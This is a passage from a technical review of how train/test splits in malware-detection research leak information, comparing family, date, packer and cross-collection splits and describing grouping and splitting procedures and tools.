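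These measurements form a grid of 184 by 184 detection rates. For a "hard" split, a random search picked ten training families and ten different test families so that each training-test pair had a detection rate close to 25%. The target was 50% for "medium" splits and 90% for "easy" splits. If the search got stuck, it accepted rates further from the target. Patel and colleagues made ten splits at each level and tested four detectors on them.

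| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees on EMBER features (XGBoost) | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| Byte 6-grams | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
| MalConvGCT | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the 33.49% is more likely to be the share of malware caught. Half of each test set is apparently benign, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate.

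The trees lost only 0.56 points on the easy splits, although no family appeared in both training and test data. Separating families therefore does not necessarily lower a score much. The loss depends on which families the researcher withholds and how well the training families represent them. Patel and colleagues chose the families for their difficulty, so scores on the three levels do not estimate how well a detector would do on the next new family. They wanted to compare detectors, and MalConvGCT beat MalConv by two points on the ordinary split but trailed it by 11 on the hard ones.

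They also tried simpler ways of choosing training families. Training on the five families that best predicted the others gave an average detection rate of about 70%, but the rate varied extremely between test families. Training on the ten that predicted others worst gave a detector that caught nearly all samples from those ten families and almost none from the rest.

### Unseen families with static and dynamic features

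Dambra and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of unfamiliar families. They trained random forests to detect malware on 670 families, with 24 or 25 files from each, and a roughly equal number of benign Windows programs. They then tested on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 other families. Because this second test set contains only malware, accuracy on it is a detection rate, and the fair comparison is with the detection rate on familiar families, which the table gives.

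| Features | Malware caught, familiar families | Malware caught, unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The static detector lost 14 points and the dynamic one lost nothing. Dambra and colleagues explain that static features can pinpoint known samples, while behaviour carries over better to new ones. The researchers split the files at random, so copies and versions of training files in the test set probably raise the static detector's score on familiar families. But the experiment does not separate that leakage from the greater difficulty of new malware. The 1,500 families absent from training had also never reached 100 files in the feed, so they may differ from the training families in other ways.

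The static detector caught 55.6% of the files from unseen families after training on 70 families, 73.5% after 370 and 81.5% after 670. Withholding many families for the test therefore also makes the detector worse, especially in a small dataset.

Joyce and colleagues tried the same idea on EMBER2024. The test set contains 2,709 files from 75 families that have at least ten test files and no training files. On those files and all 303,000 benign test files, their detector had a PR-AUC of 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 on the full test set. They conclude that detection clearly degrades on new families. But PR-AUC also falls when malware becomes rarer, and here malware was about 1% of the files instead of half. A detector that catches 94.48% of malware and flags 1% of benign files has a precision of 99% on the full test set but 46% on this one. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much harder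 the new families were.

Some of those 75 families may also be old code under a new name, as Kluh seems to be. Splitting by family doesn't make the measured false positive rate more reliable, because benign programs have no families and the researcher has to group them another way, for instance by component. It also doesn't separate packers. UPX alone had packed 14% of the malware that Dambra and colleagues collected for their 670 families, so a split by family would leave its stub in both the training and test data.

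For family classification, the rule cannot work at all, because a model cannot name a family it has no example of.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

In *TESSERACT*, first posted in 2018, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published detectors of Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99. They blamed unrealistic splits and proposed three constraints:

- every training app must be older than every test app;
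- the benign and malicious apps in each test period must come from that same period;
- the share of malware in the test must be realistic.

The second constraint prevents a classifier from separating malware from benign apps by signs of age, as it could if the malware were from 2014 and the benign apps from 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues tested three published classifiers under these constraints on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

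EMBER2024 follows the first two constraints. Its 12 test weeks come after its 52 training weeks, and each week has equal numbers of malicious and benign files. The headline result, detection of 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, therefore does not rely on information from the future. A test set that is half malware is far from realistic, but detection and false positive rates do not depend on that share.

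A test set from later weeks may still include programs from the training data. Joyce and colleagues infer from the high scores that their features remain effective through several weeks of change in malware. But they removed near-duplicates only within each week, so the scores may be high partly because programs from the training weeks reappeared in the test weeks. They did not test the detector without those programs.

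### Why old programs return

Antivirus feeds also carry old files. In Dambra and colleagues' balanced malware set, 37.8% of the files had first reached VirusTotal more than a year before the researchers collected them. A split by collection date would treat these files as new. EMBER2024 avoids that problem by using the date of first submission, but a repacked or rebuilt copy of an old program has a new hash and therefore a new date, as does every update of a benign program.

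The IoT genealogy shows how long a strain can last. New samples of a typical Mirai variant kept appearing for 103 days on average, and those of a Gafgyt variant for 283 days. This allows a rough estimate of how many variants a dated split would share. Suppose new variants start at a steady rate of r per day, each stays active for d days on average, and the test period lasts w days. At the cut-off date about r × d variants are active, and another r × w start during the test. The share of test variants that had already appeared before the cut-off is therefore about

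d/(d + w).

For a test period of 84 days, as in EMBER2024, this gives 55% for Mirai and 77% for Gafgyt. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because a variant whose samples appear months apart might have none in the test period, and new Mirai variants did not appear at a steady rate. Windows malware may also behave differently. Still, a cut-off date in the middle of a stream of variants will separate few of them.

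A longer test period lowers the share of test files whose programs also appear in the training data, as in Larson and Leach's dated split of MOTIF. Malware also changes more over a longer period, so the score falls for two reasons.

### Why separate programs can come from the wrong years

A split by program has the opposite weakness, because it lets a detector train on files newer than its test files. If a researcher randomly splits the programs in a dataset covering 2020 to 2024, the training data will contain no relatives of a test program from 2021, but they will include hundreds of unrelated programs from 2024. Benign files have the same problem, since many programs adopt new compilers and libraries at about the same time.

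A researcher can apply both rules by picking a cut-off date, training on earlier files and testing only on programs whose first version appeared later. New versions of old programs then have to be removed from the test or put in a separate one. By the estimate above, a 12-week test on Gafgyt would lose about three-quarters of its variants, leaving only the youngest.

VirusTotal's first-seen date can be long after someone wrote the program, so the earliest version in a dataset may not be the earliest in existence. This delay matters less for exact copies than for deciding which program came first.

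### Testing on someone else's collection

Splits by program, family or date usually divide a single collection, so any quirk in how its makers gathered files appears in both the training and test data. Testing on another collection can expose such quirks. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on EMBER's 2018 release and BODMAS together and tested them on four other collections of Windows files that use the same features. They cut the 2,381 features to between 128 and 384 and tuned four kinds of tree model.

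Their best detector on the original data used LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, with 384 features. The table shows that detector's results on each collection.

| Test data | Period | AUROC | Malware caught at 1% FPR | Malware caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER and BODMAS, test part | Up to 2018, and 2019–2020 | 0.998 | 97.50% | 91.25% |
| TRITIUM, threats found in use | 2022 | 0.998 | 96.28% | 81.10% |
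| INFERNO, attack tools used by security testers | Not given | 0.977 | 86.47% | 81.91% |
| SOREL-20M, test part | 2017–2019 for the whole collection | 0.949 | 35.46% | 14.78% |
| ERMDS, obfuscated files | 2022 | 0.550 | 9.36% | 2.97% |

Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results on SOREL-20M and ERMDS to differences in the data, changes over time and obfuscation. Time cannot explain much of the SOREL-20M result, because that collection overlaps in date with EMBER and predates BODMAS. TRITIUM is at least a year newer than all the training data, yet scores on it were almost the same as on the original test at a 1% false-positive rate. The makers of the collections may have gathered or labelled files differently. The feature values may also differ, since the original EMBER code depends on old versions of a parsing library, and another version could produce different values for the same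 file.

On ERMDS the detector was close to guessing, yet its F1 was 83.73%. Flagging every file would give about the same F1 if malware is the larger class. Vieira and colleagues list the larger class as benign, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The INFERNO result at a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on about one of that collection's 1,432 benign files.

Adding ERMDS to the training data barely changed the score on the original test, but the LightGBM model's AUROC on SOREL-20M fell from 0.949 to 0.654. A random split of the combined training data did not reveal this drop, because both sides of the split contained the same mixture.

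Vieira and colleagues do not describe checking for files or programs that occur in more than one collection. Common software, such as Windows system files, could easily be in several of them. Any overlap would have raised the scores, so it cannot explain the failures, but it could account for part of the success on TRITIUM. A cross-collection test also changes the programs, families, packers, dates and labels together, so a low score could be due to any of these changes.

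### The separations side by side

The table compares how these methods handle each channel of leakage. The last column covers shortcuts that come from how a collection was made. "Blocks" applies only if the researcher has correct groups, names or dates.

| Method | Copies and versions of a program | Packer stubs and shared libraries | Training data newer than the test | Quirks of a collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
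| Program-level separation | Blocks | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Withheld packer | Leaves copies made with other packers | Blocks that packer's stub, leaves libraries | Leaves | Leaves |
| Withheld families | Blocks for malware, leaves for benign files | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Cut-off date | Leaves programs that span the cut-off | Leaves | Blocks | Leaves, except differences in age between the classes |
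| Another collection | Leaves programs found in both | Leaves | Blocks only if every test file is newer | Exposes quirks that the two collections do not share |

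## Whether programs already seen belong in the test

Every split described so far removes files that a detector would have to classify in use. On an office computer, a detector scans this month's release of a text editor and a repacked copy of last month's password stealer, as well as programs that nobody has collected before. The main objection to program-level separation is that a test should resemble this work, so a test without copies and new versions of known programs misstates how useful the detector is.

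Known programs reappear as new files. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) describes how attackers redistribute the same Android malware with a new icon or background. Legitimate programs recur too, because every update is a new file. Zhao and colleagues add that an update can introduce malicious code into a harmless app, so a detector has to judge each version separately.

### Matching the test to the use

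Allamanis, a critic of duplicated data, supports the second premise. He advises researchers to ask what data the finished tool will work on, and to remove duplicates if that data contains none. For code completion he removes them, because a developer who wants an existing passage pastes it instead of typing it. His network correctly predicted 17.7% of identifiers (the names programmers give to variables and functions) when the test included copies of training files, and 8.6% when it did not. The lower figure is closer to what a developer would experience.

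His counterexample is JSNice, a tool that suggests meaningful variable names for JavaScript code whose original names have been removed. Its developers told Allamanis that people often submit bundles containing common libraries in various versions. Because recognising known libraries is then part of the task, Allamanis agrees that JSNice should train and test on all the versions. On a random split of a JavaScript collection, the JSNice model named 55.04% of variables correctly when the test included copies and 34.44% when it did not. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a bundle of old libraries, and the lower one for new code.

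Malware detection resembles the JSNice case because detectors keep encountering known programs. Zhao and colleagues obscure this in a footnote, saying that the "true" data distribution should contain no duplicates, although the real-world one could. Allamanis treats the absence of duplicates as an assumption about particular applications.

Still, a realistic test needs much more than copies of training programs. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that detectors that classify programs by their behaviour scored over 90% under the usual evaluation methods but performed far worse on records from real users' machines. The causes included wrong labels, changes in the data and spurious features, and leaving copies in the test would correct none of them.

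The objection also depends on the unstated assumptions that the learned model has to handle known programs on its own and that copies are about as common in the test as in service.

### What signatures already catch

A defender can recognise exact copies of known files with a list of hashes, and many altered copies with signatures, without using a learned model. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) found antivirus products ineffective at catching malware in real time, but still useful as a first line that quickly filters out malware already reported. On this view, the learned model is useful for the remaining files, so the test should consist of those.

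*AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) provides figures for checking this reply. For a competition funded by the US Navy, the researchers tested eight commercial detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. They delivered each file to a fresh virtual machine, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited again. The malware included about 26,000 Windows programs from public collections and about 1,000 never seen before. The table gives the share of each group that the detectors caught.

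| Detector | Public malware | New malware |
|---|---|---|
| Signature tool 1 | 68.2% | 3.8% |
| Signature tool 2 | 76.6% | 4.4% |
| Machine-learning tool 1 | 80.7% | 45.5% |
| Machine-learning tool 2 | 87.9% | 40.1% |
| Machine-learning tool 3 | 59.8% | 38.1% |
| Machine-learning tool 4 | 71.0% | 27.8% |
| Network detector (machine learning) | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| File-scoring algorithm (machine learning) | 93.6% | 59.7% |

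The reply is right about new malware, of which the signature tools missed more than 95%, but only partly right about known malware. The signature tools missed roughly a quarter to a third of the public files, and four of the six machine-learning systems caught more of them than either signature tool did. The file-scoring algorithm caught 468 public files that no other detector flagged.

A learned model can therefore be useful on known programs too, but a high score on them does not measure that usefulness. The relevant figure is how many known programs the model catches that signatures miss.

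The comparison is rough because the vendors did not disclose their training data, so whether a file was public is only a stand-in for whether it was in that data. The competition ruled out detectors that rely on a cloud connection, so known files may be easier to catch in practice than the table suggests.

### Copies in the dataset and in the field

The second assumption is harder to defend, because the share of copies varies widely between research collections. *Better Call Graphs* reports that about 51% of 100,000 apps from MalNet were duplicates, while Zhao and colleagues found few apps with repeated bytecode in RmvDroid. These two collections cannot both match the share in the field, and their makers did not choose the shares to match it.

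The proportion of copies in each class can also be unrealistic. In Kurlandski and colleagues' Windows collection, most of the malware files were surplus copies, but few of the benign files were. A random split of such a collection simulates conditions in which malware often recurs and legitimate software is almost always new, whereas much of the legitimate software a detector scans in deployment is an update of a familiar program.

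*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) compares the files that people submit to VirusTotal with those on customers' Windows machines. In one month, VirusTotal's feed contained reports on 39.8 million files, while one antivirus vendor's telemetry contained queries about 686.5 million. The feed is biased towards malware, partly because contributors may share only suspicious files. The study also cites an earlier finding that 94% of the files in antivirus telemetry appeared on only one device, and that among these files benign ones outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1.

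A file found on one device may still be a customised build of a well-known program, so the 94% is not the share of new programs. The share of known programs also depends on whether one counts distinct files or scans. A browser installer on a million computers appears once in a dataset but a million times in a year's scanning. A firm can measure the share in its own logs, but a researcher cannot determine it from a public collection.

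### Two Android case studies

Liu and colleagues examined how removing leaked files changes comparisons like those in published work. In both of their case studies of Android malware detection, the training apps were older than the test apps. Even so, many test apps had the same representation as a training app, or nearly the same one.

They used two criteria to find these apps. The first is that a test app and a training app have identical feature vectors, which makes them the same input to the model. Accuracy on such test apps is therefore close to accuracy on the training data, except where the two apps have different labels.

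The second criterion is for embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent an app. Two embeddings u and v are rarely identical, so the researchers looked for pairs with a high cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, as (1, 2) and (2, 4) do, and 0 when they are at right angles.

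The second criterion needs more care than the first because a network trained to separate malware from benign apps tends to place malicious apps near one another, even if they share no code. A loose threshold would remove apps that are merely easy to classify, making the test harder for reasons unrelated to leakage.

Liu and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which, unlike F1, does not depend on the proportion of malware in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 2% of benign apps, whether or not the apps are leaked. On 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps, its F1 is 86.5%. If 60% of the malicious apps and 10% of the benign ones are leaked, removing them leaves 400 malicious and 8,100 benign apps. The detector's F1 falls to 78.1%, although its error rates on malicious and benign apps are unchanged. Its balanced accuracy is 94% on both tests.

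In the first case study, average scores fell after the leaked apps were removed, but the study's conclusion held. In the second, a graph neural network did worse than a random forest on the full test but better on the remaining apps, probably because the random forest had benefited more from test apps that resembled its training data, as in the earlier invented example of a ranking reversal.

The deployment objection supports the original ranking if a firm receives leaked and clean apps in the same proportions as the test set, since the random forest would then make fewer mistakes. But a firm that already looks up known apps would do better with the graph neural network, because the lookup handles many of the leaked apps that raised the random forest's score.

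Liu and colleagues accept that apps resembling older ones turn up in real use. They question whether a score reflects memorisation or generalisation, because testing a model on apps it could have memorised cannot show that it has learned to recognise malicious behaviour. They also propose a detector that takes leakage into account and report that it improves overall detection. So known apps can help a detector even when they are poor evidence of what it has learned.

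### Harder, smaller and more variable tests

One problem with strict splits is that they can be harder than any real use. A test that withholds UPX from training, for example, shows how a detector performs when its makers have never collected a UPX file, and no antivirus firm is in that position. Detectors much more often face a new program packed with a familiar packer. Researchers interested in everyday performance can test that case by separating programs while keeping the same packers in both the training and test data.

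Testing on withheld programs is fairly close to ordinary use. Allamanis points out that developers often deploy a model on the codebase it was trained on, yet the model still has to work on code that was not there during training. Similarly, an antivirus firm that retrains every week has last week's files in its training data, but its model must still classify the new programs that arrive next week.

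Removing groups changes the class mix, which can also shift a score by itself. Larson and Leach's network correctly classified 97.10% of the malware images in MaleVis's published test split. When they included the 1,482 images of legitimate software, accuracy fell to 87.66%, because this class makes up 29% of the test images but only 4% of the training images. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, was 95.80%. A reader could wrongly attribute the fall in accuracy to some other change in the test.

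Reporting balanced accuracy, or separate rates for each class, reduces this problem but does not remove it when the mix within a class changes, for example when the remaining benign files are mostly installers.

A strict test can also be too small to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of n independent benign files, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a detector with that rate would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. By the earlier estimate, only about 5% of the benign files in Aghakhani and colleagues' withheld-packer test, or some 260 files per packer, contained programs absent from training. Even with no false alarms among 260 files, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 benign files with no false alarms, and more if some are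 versions of the same program.

A practical limit of strict tests, which exclude programs seen in training, is that they can leave the false positive rate on new software uncertain, and adding seen files does not reduce that uncertainty. Thousands of benign files with copies in the training data give a precise estimate of the rate only on known software.

The result can depend heavily on which programs the researcher holds out. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six Android malware detectors on 18 splits, each with two years of apps for training and apps from the next two years for testing. They kept only the latest version of each app. On apps from AndroZoo, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, and every detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split. The detectors' scores tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that much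 of the variation came from the data.

These splits withheld time periods rather than programs, but the warning also applies to program-level separation. The score from one set of withheld groups is a single draw from a wide range of possible scores. A random split hides this variation because each part resembles the whole collection, so the score is stable partly because the test repeats the training data. Repeating the test with different groups withheld and reporting the spread of scores is a better remedy than a random split.

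Tegegn and Rubin's study also shows that a test without seen programs may still give high scores to classifiers that ignore what the code does. They trained a deliberately naive classifier on only the names of the packages that contain an app's classes. It performed about as well as the published detectors, and sometimes better. Developers and libraries reuse package names across apps, which may explain part of its success.

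### Seen and unseen files side by side

Most of the dispute over whether seen files belong in the test comes from using one number to answer several questions. A seen file here is one whose program, in any version or derivative, is also in the training data.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All test files together | How well would the detector do on more files drawn from the same collection? |
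| Seen files only | How reliably does it recognise known programs after an update or repacking? |
| Unseen files only | How well does it judge programs that were not in the training data? |
| Seen and unseen, weighted by their shares in service | How many files will it get right for a particular user? |

The last score can be calculated from the two before it with the mixture formula, by replacing the leaked share of the test set with the share of seen files that a firm receives. A firm can use its own shares for malware and for benign files, which it could not do with a single score for the whole test.

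In the results from Bridges and colleagues, which tool catches more malware depends on how much of it is new. Signature tool 2 caught more public malware than machine-learning tool 4 (76.6% against 71.0%), but far less new malware (4.4% against 27.8%). Tool 4 catches more in total only if over 19% of the malware is new. For machine-learning tool 3, the threshold is 33%. About 2% of the malware in the whole competition was new, and Bridges and colleagues think the share in the field may be even lower.

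New malware may do more damage than known malware, so its frequency is not the only consideration. *Beyond the Hype* (2020), an earlier test by some of the same researchers, concluded that the signature tool was better if every missed file costs the same. In the later competition's cost model, with 1% of malware new, the machine-learning tools began to overtake both signature tools when the maximum loss from a new file reached about $35,500, compared with $1,000 for a known one. A firm can make this calculation only if the test reports detection rates for new and known malware separately.

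Reporting results separately for seen and unseen programs still requires deciding which programs count as seen. Training on a program helps a model classify a new release, a fork and a packed copy of it to different degrees, and researchers can reasonably disagree about which of these to include. Reporting exact copies, altered copies and new programs as three groups would let readers decide for themselves, if each group has enough files.

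Reporting accuracy separately for programs seen in training and for new ones takes little extra work, because the researcher can score both with one trained model. On the published split of MaleVis, Larson and Leach's network was 15.8 points less accurate on images of new programs than on images of programs seen in training, so a reader needs both figures. On Dumpware10's published split the gap was 1.8 points, within the margin of error, so it hardly matters whether the seen programs stay in the test.

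## Building and checking a separated split

To leave known programs out of a test or score them separately, researchers first have to work out which files belong to the same program. They then have to split the files so that each program's files stay together, and check that the split worked.

### The procedure

```
for each file f:
    record product, version, packer, source, first-seen date
    unpack f, or mark it as opaque
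    put f in a group of its own

for each pair of files f, g:
    if the records name the same program,
       or neither is opaque and similarity(f, g) >= threshold:
        merge the groups of f and g

for each group, largest first:
    assign it to the part (training, validation or test)
    that is furthest below its target for the group's class

drop files on the wrong side of the cut-off date
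compare every test file with the training files
```

The researcher uses records of each file's source before testing files for similarity, because the records can link files that no comparison would match, such as a program and its Themida-packed copy. The researcher has to make these records while collecting the files, since a file rarely shows which download page or package it came from. The researcher leaves files that can't be unpacked out of the similarity test, which would mostly compare their packer stubs.

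Stripping out random details before comparing programs helps reveal near-copies. In *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings*, Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019) had many scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language, that differed only in file names, IP addresses or spacing. They replaced every digit with an asterisk, ignored words found in 100 scripts or fewer, and treated scripts with the same remaining set of words as copies. This cut 198,477 labelled scripts to 116,976.

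A standard algorithm called union-find can merge the groups. Each match joins two groups into one, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up together even if A and C have little in common.

Researchers should store each kind of match separately so that they can rebuild the split under a narrower or wider definition of a match. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) does this for malicious skills, the packages of instructions and code that AI agents load. It distinguishes identical content, content that becomes identical once the text is normalised, and skills with the same structure. Removing identical content cut 852 records, about 10% of the malicious ones, and normalising merged only 23 more. The benchmark uses the structural groups to build and audit its splits.

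### Twelve files and one library

The invented collection below has twelve files. Some of the programs contain the same encryption library, which is also a separate file in the collection.

| Files | Program | Class | Functions in each file | First seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | Two versions of a chat program | Benign | 150, of which 60 from the library | January, August |
| B1, B2 | Two versions of a backup tool | Benign | 150, of which 60 from the library | February, September |
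| E | A text editor | Benign | 150 | March |
| L | The encryption library | Benign | 60 | January |
| R1, R2 | Two versions of a ransomware program | Malicious | 150, of which 60 from the library | March, October |
| S1, S2, S3 | A password stealer, its UPX-packed copy and a rewritten version | Malicious | 100 | April, May, November |
| X | Unknown, in a custom packer | Malicious | Unreadable | June |

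The similarity of two files is defined here as the number of functions found in both, divided by the number found in either. Two versions of the chat program have 130 functions in common, so their similarity is 130/170, or 76%. Two versions of the backup tool or of the ransomware have the same similarity. Of the stealer's three files, S2 is identical to S1 after unpacking, while S3 keeps only 50 of S1's functions, which gives 50/150, or 33%. A threshold of 30% seems sensible because it keeps all three files together.

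Unrelated programs that contain the library have a similarity of 60/240, or 25%, and do not match. But the library file has a similarity of 60/150, or 40%, to each of the six files that include it, so it matches all of them. Union-find therefore puts the chat program, the backup tool, the ransomware and the library in one group of seven files.

X could be a packed copy of the ransomware or the stealer, so it might cause leakage whether it is placed in training or test. The researcher can only set it aside or report its score separately. The giant group holds seven of the other eleven files, including five of the six benign ones. If that group goes into training, the text editor is the only benign test file.

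### Breaking up the giant group

| Remedy | Groups that result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the library's functions | Six, one per program, with the library on its own | The researcher must identify library code, which can still be in both training and test |
| Raise the threshold to 50% | Seven, because S3 is now separate from S1 and S2 | A relative of a training program can end up in the test |
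| Drop the library file | Five, one per remaining program | The dataset loses a file and no longer covers the library |

No threshold works here, because any value high enough to remove the library's 40% links also removes the 33% link between the stealer and its rewritten version.

Ignoring library code works best in this example, but the library stays in the files given to the detector, where it can still act as a shortcut. The researcher also needs a way to recognise libraries. Treating any widely used function as library code is risky, because malware authors reuse malicious code too. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018) examined code that recurs in the source of different malware. One large group contained ordinary data-structure libraries, but another contained code for infection, spreading and attacks on the victim. Two viruses, Simile and Metaphor.1d, shared more than 10,900 lines of assembly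 code. Ignoring such code would remove evidence that the programs are related.

Dropping a single bridging file loses little data, but finding the smallest set of files to drop from a large collection is a hard problem. *Lo-Hi* (2023), a benchmark for drug discovery, had this problem with molecules, 95% of which fell into one group. Splitting first and then discarding test molecules too similar to the training data removed 17.0% of one dataset and 14.2% of another. An optimiser that looked for the fewest removals discarded only 1.5% and 3.8%. In a software collection, the dropped files would tend to be libraries, installers and bundles, so the test would be less informative about those.

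### Why assignment is hard

Suppose the researcher ignores the library code and puts the backup tool and the ransomware in the test set. The test set then has two benign and two malicious files, and the training set has four benign and three malicious files. No malware is left for validation, because the collection has only two identifiable malicious programs and the files of each must stay together.

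A cut-off at the end of June removes more files. B1 and R1 are too old for the test set, and C2 and S3 are too new for the training set. Moving them to the other side would put versions of the same program on both sides of the split, so the researcher has to drop them. Of the eleven files, five remain for training and two for testing.

In a larger collection, the researcher may want each part to have a given size, the right share of malware, a realistic mix of packers and files from the right period. There are 3^30, or about 200 trillion, ways to assign thirty groups to three parts. Even choosing whole groups that add up to one exact size is a form of the subset-sum problem, which has no known method that is fast in every case. Assigning the largest groups first usually comes close to the target sizes if there are many small groups to fill the gaps, but it can fail when a few groups hold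 most of the files. Sometimes no assignment meets all the constraints.

The problem is also hard when the groups are not fully separate and the researcher wants to minimise the similarity that remains between the parts. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) proved this in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* for the problem their tool addresses. The tool, designed for biological data, measures leakage as the sum of the similarities between all pairs of items in different parts. It minimises this sum while keeping each part, and each class within it, close to its target size.

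The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, dividing the nodes of a network into equal sets while cutting as few links as possible. Each node becomes a data item, and two items have a similarity of 1 if a link joins them and 0 if not. The leakage then equals the number of links cut. A fast method for finding the best data split would therefore also solve the network problem, and the standard belief is that no fast method can.

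### What general tools do

DataSAIL simplifies the splitting problem by sorting the items into a fixed number of clusters, then using integer linear programming to find a good assignment of those clusters to the training and test sets. On one chemical dataset, 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 brought no improvement. DataSAIL accepts any data for which the user supplies similarities or distances, so a researcher could give it TLSH distances between programs.

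A split with low total similarity between training and test data can still contain a few close matches. *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested several splitting tools on simulated peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. DataSAIL left 46.5% of test items within the chosen distance of a training item, compared with 98.4% for a random split and 1.9% for the paper's own tool. Splits from all the similarity-aware tools still gave accurate estimates of performance on new data. In a malware collection, however, a single packed copy of a training program in the test set is a leak, so limiting the closest match suits program-level separation better than keeping total similarity low.

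Their earlier tool, *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026), follows the procedure above more closely. It links every pair of items closer than a threshold and can use the resulting groups directly. If a group is too large, the tool can divide it into communities, which are sets of items with many links among themselves and few to other items. As an optional last step, it removes every training item linked to a test item.

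In the twelve-file collection, the library file would probably join the community of one of the three programs that contain it. If that program went into training and either of the others into the test set, the last step would remove the library file, as in the third remedy.

A million files form about 500 billion pairs, so comparing them all is slow. Refnd instead finds close pairs with an index that links each item to some of its nearest neighbours, though it misses a few pairs. The index works with distances that violate the triangle inequality, such as TLSH's, and users can supply their own distance function. ReLaG, which uses the same kind of index, split 3.1 million peptides in 1.7 hours. Lavertu and colleagues estimate that an older tool would have needed about two weeks.

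ReLaG can also choose the threshold using unlabelled files like those the model will classify in use, such as last week's uploads to an antivirus firm. It tries many thresholds and picks the one at which groups of new files are about as far from the training groups as the training groups are from one another. If no threshold makes these distances match, the new files differ too much from the collection for any split of it to imitate them.

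*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, November 2026) provides 31 splitting methods behind one interface. One keeps user-defined groups whole, and another keeps near-duplicates together. Others deliberately place near-duplicates on both sides of the split. A researcher can train the same detector on both kinds of split to see how much leakage could add to its score, although the test files will differ between the two.

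All these tools were introduced with demonstrations on data other than malware. They also don't account for product names or packing records unless the user builds these in, for example by setting the distance between a program and its packed copy to zero.

### Checks on a finished split

A researcher can test the grouping step before the split by adding copies whose origin is known. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a collection of malware from targeted attacks, describes such a test set of 1,181 files in 221 groups. The researchers made small changes to programs, such as renaming registers, inserting idle instructions or changing text strings, and confirmed in a sandbox that the behaviour stayed the same. A grouping method should put the files from each group back together. Passing this test would not show that the method can recognise a program whose author has rewritten half of it. For packed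 copies, Aghakhani and colleagues' dataset can serve the same purpose because it records each file's original.

After splitting, the researcher should measure the distance from each test file to its closest training file and look at the distribution of these distances. The distance measure should differ from the one used for grouping. If TLSH defined the groups, a TLSH comparison will show no close pairs even if many test files are recompiled copies of programs in the training set. A comparison of functions might reveal these copies.

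Scores can then be broken down by that distance. Lavertu and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual potency against bacteria in a random split of peptides. The correlation was 0.73 for the 1,494 test peptides at least 80% identical to a training peptide, but 0.50 for the 231 at most 50% identical to any. A similar gap in a supposedly separated malware split would suggest that the grouping missed some relatives, though distant files can also be harder for other reasons.

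The nearest-neighbour classifier that Allamanis recommends is a further check that takes little compute. On the five image benchmarks where leakage mattered, its score fell by 16.8 to 33.8 points when Larson and Leach removed the copies. A good score does not prove leakage, however, because members of a malware family resemble one another, and looking up a similar file is a reasonable way to name the family. On MOTIF's feature vectors, which contain few near-duplicates, the classifier still reached 69.0%, only about five points below gradient-boosted trees.

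Another check is to repeat the experiment while keeping larger and larger units whole on one side of the split. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) did this for models that predict how soon programmers will remove a line of code. The score was the share of pairs of lines that the models ranked in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 when lines from the same file stayed together, about 0.75 when lines from the same commit or the same directory did, and 0.72 when the models trained on the past and predicted the future. Lines added together tend to have the same outcome, so splitting by file had let the models use the outcomes of training lines to predict those of test lines from the same commit.

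For malware, the data could be split by file, code species, program or family. A large fall in score from the code-species split to the program split means that the detector had gained from seeing other versions or packed copies of the test programs in training. A further fall from program to family is harder to interpret, because it may reflect either relatives that the program split missed or malware that is less familiar. Gurov's score was lowest when whole projects stayed together, but that split measures how well a model transfers to unseen projects rather than how well it predicts the future of known ones.

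A classifier can also be trained to tell training files from test files, and Splytters includes a report on how different the two parts are. A difference between them does not necessarily make the test hard. Larson and Shah split a set of film-review sentences into two parts that a classifier could distinguish almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), yet the model being tested was as accurate as on a random split. The parts differed mainly in sentence length, which had little effect on that model.

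### Models pre-trained on public text and code

These checks cover only the researcher's own training set. A test program may still have been in the text and code used to pre-train a general language model.

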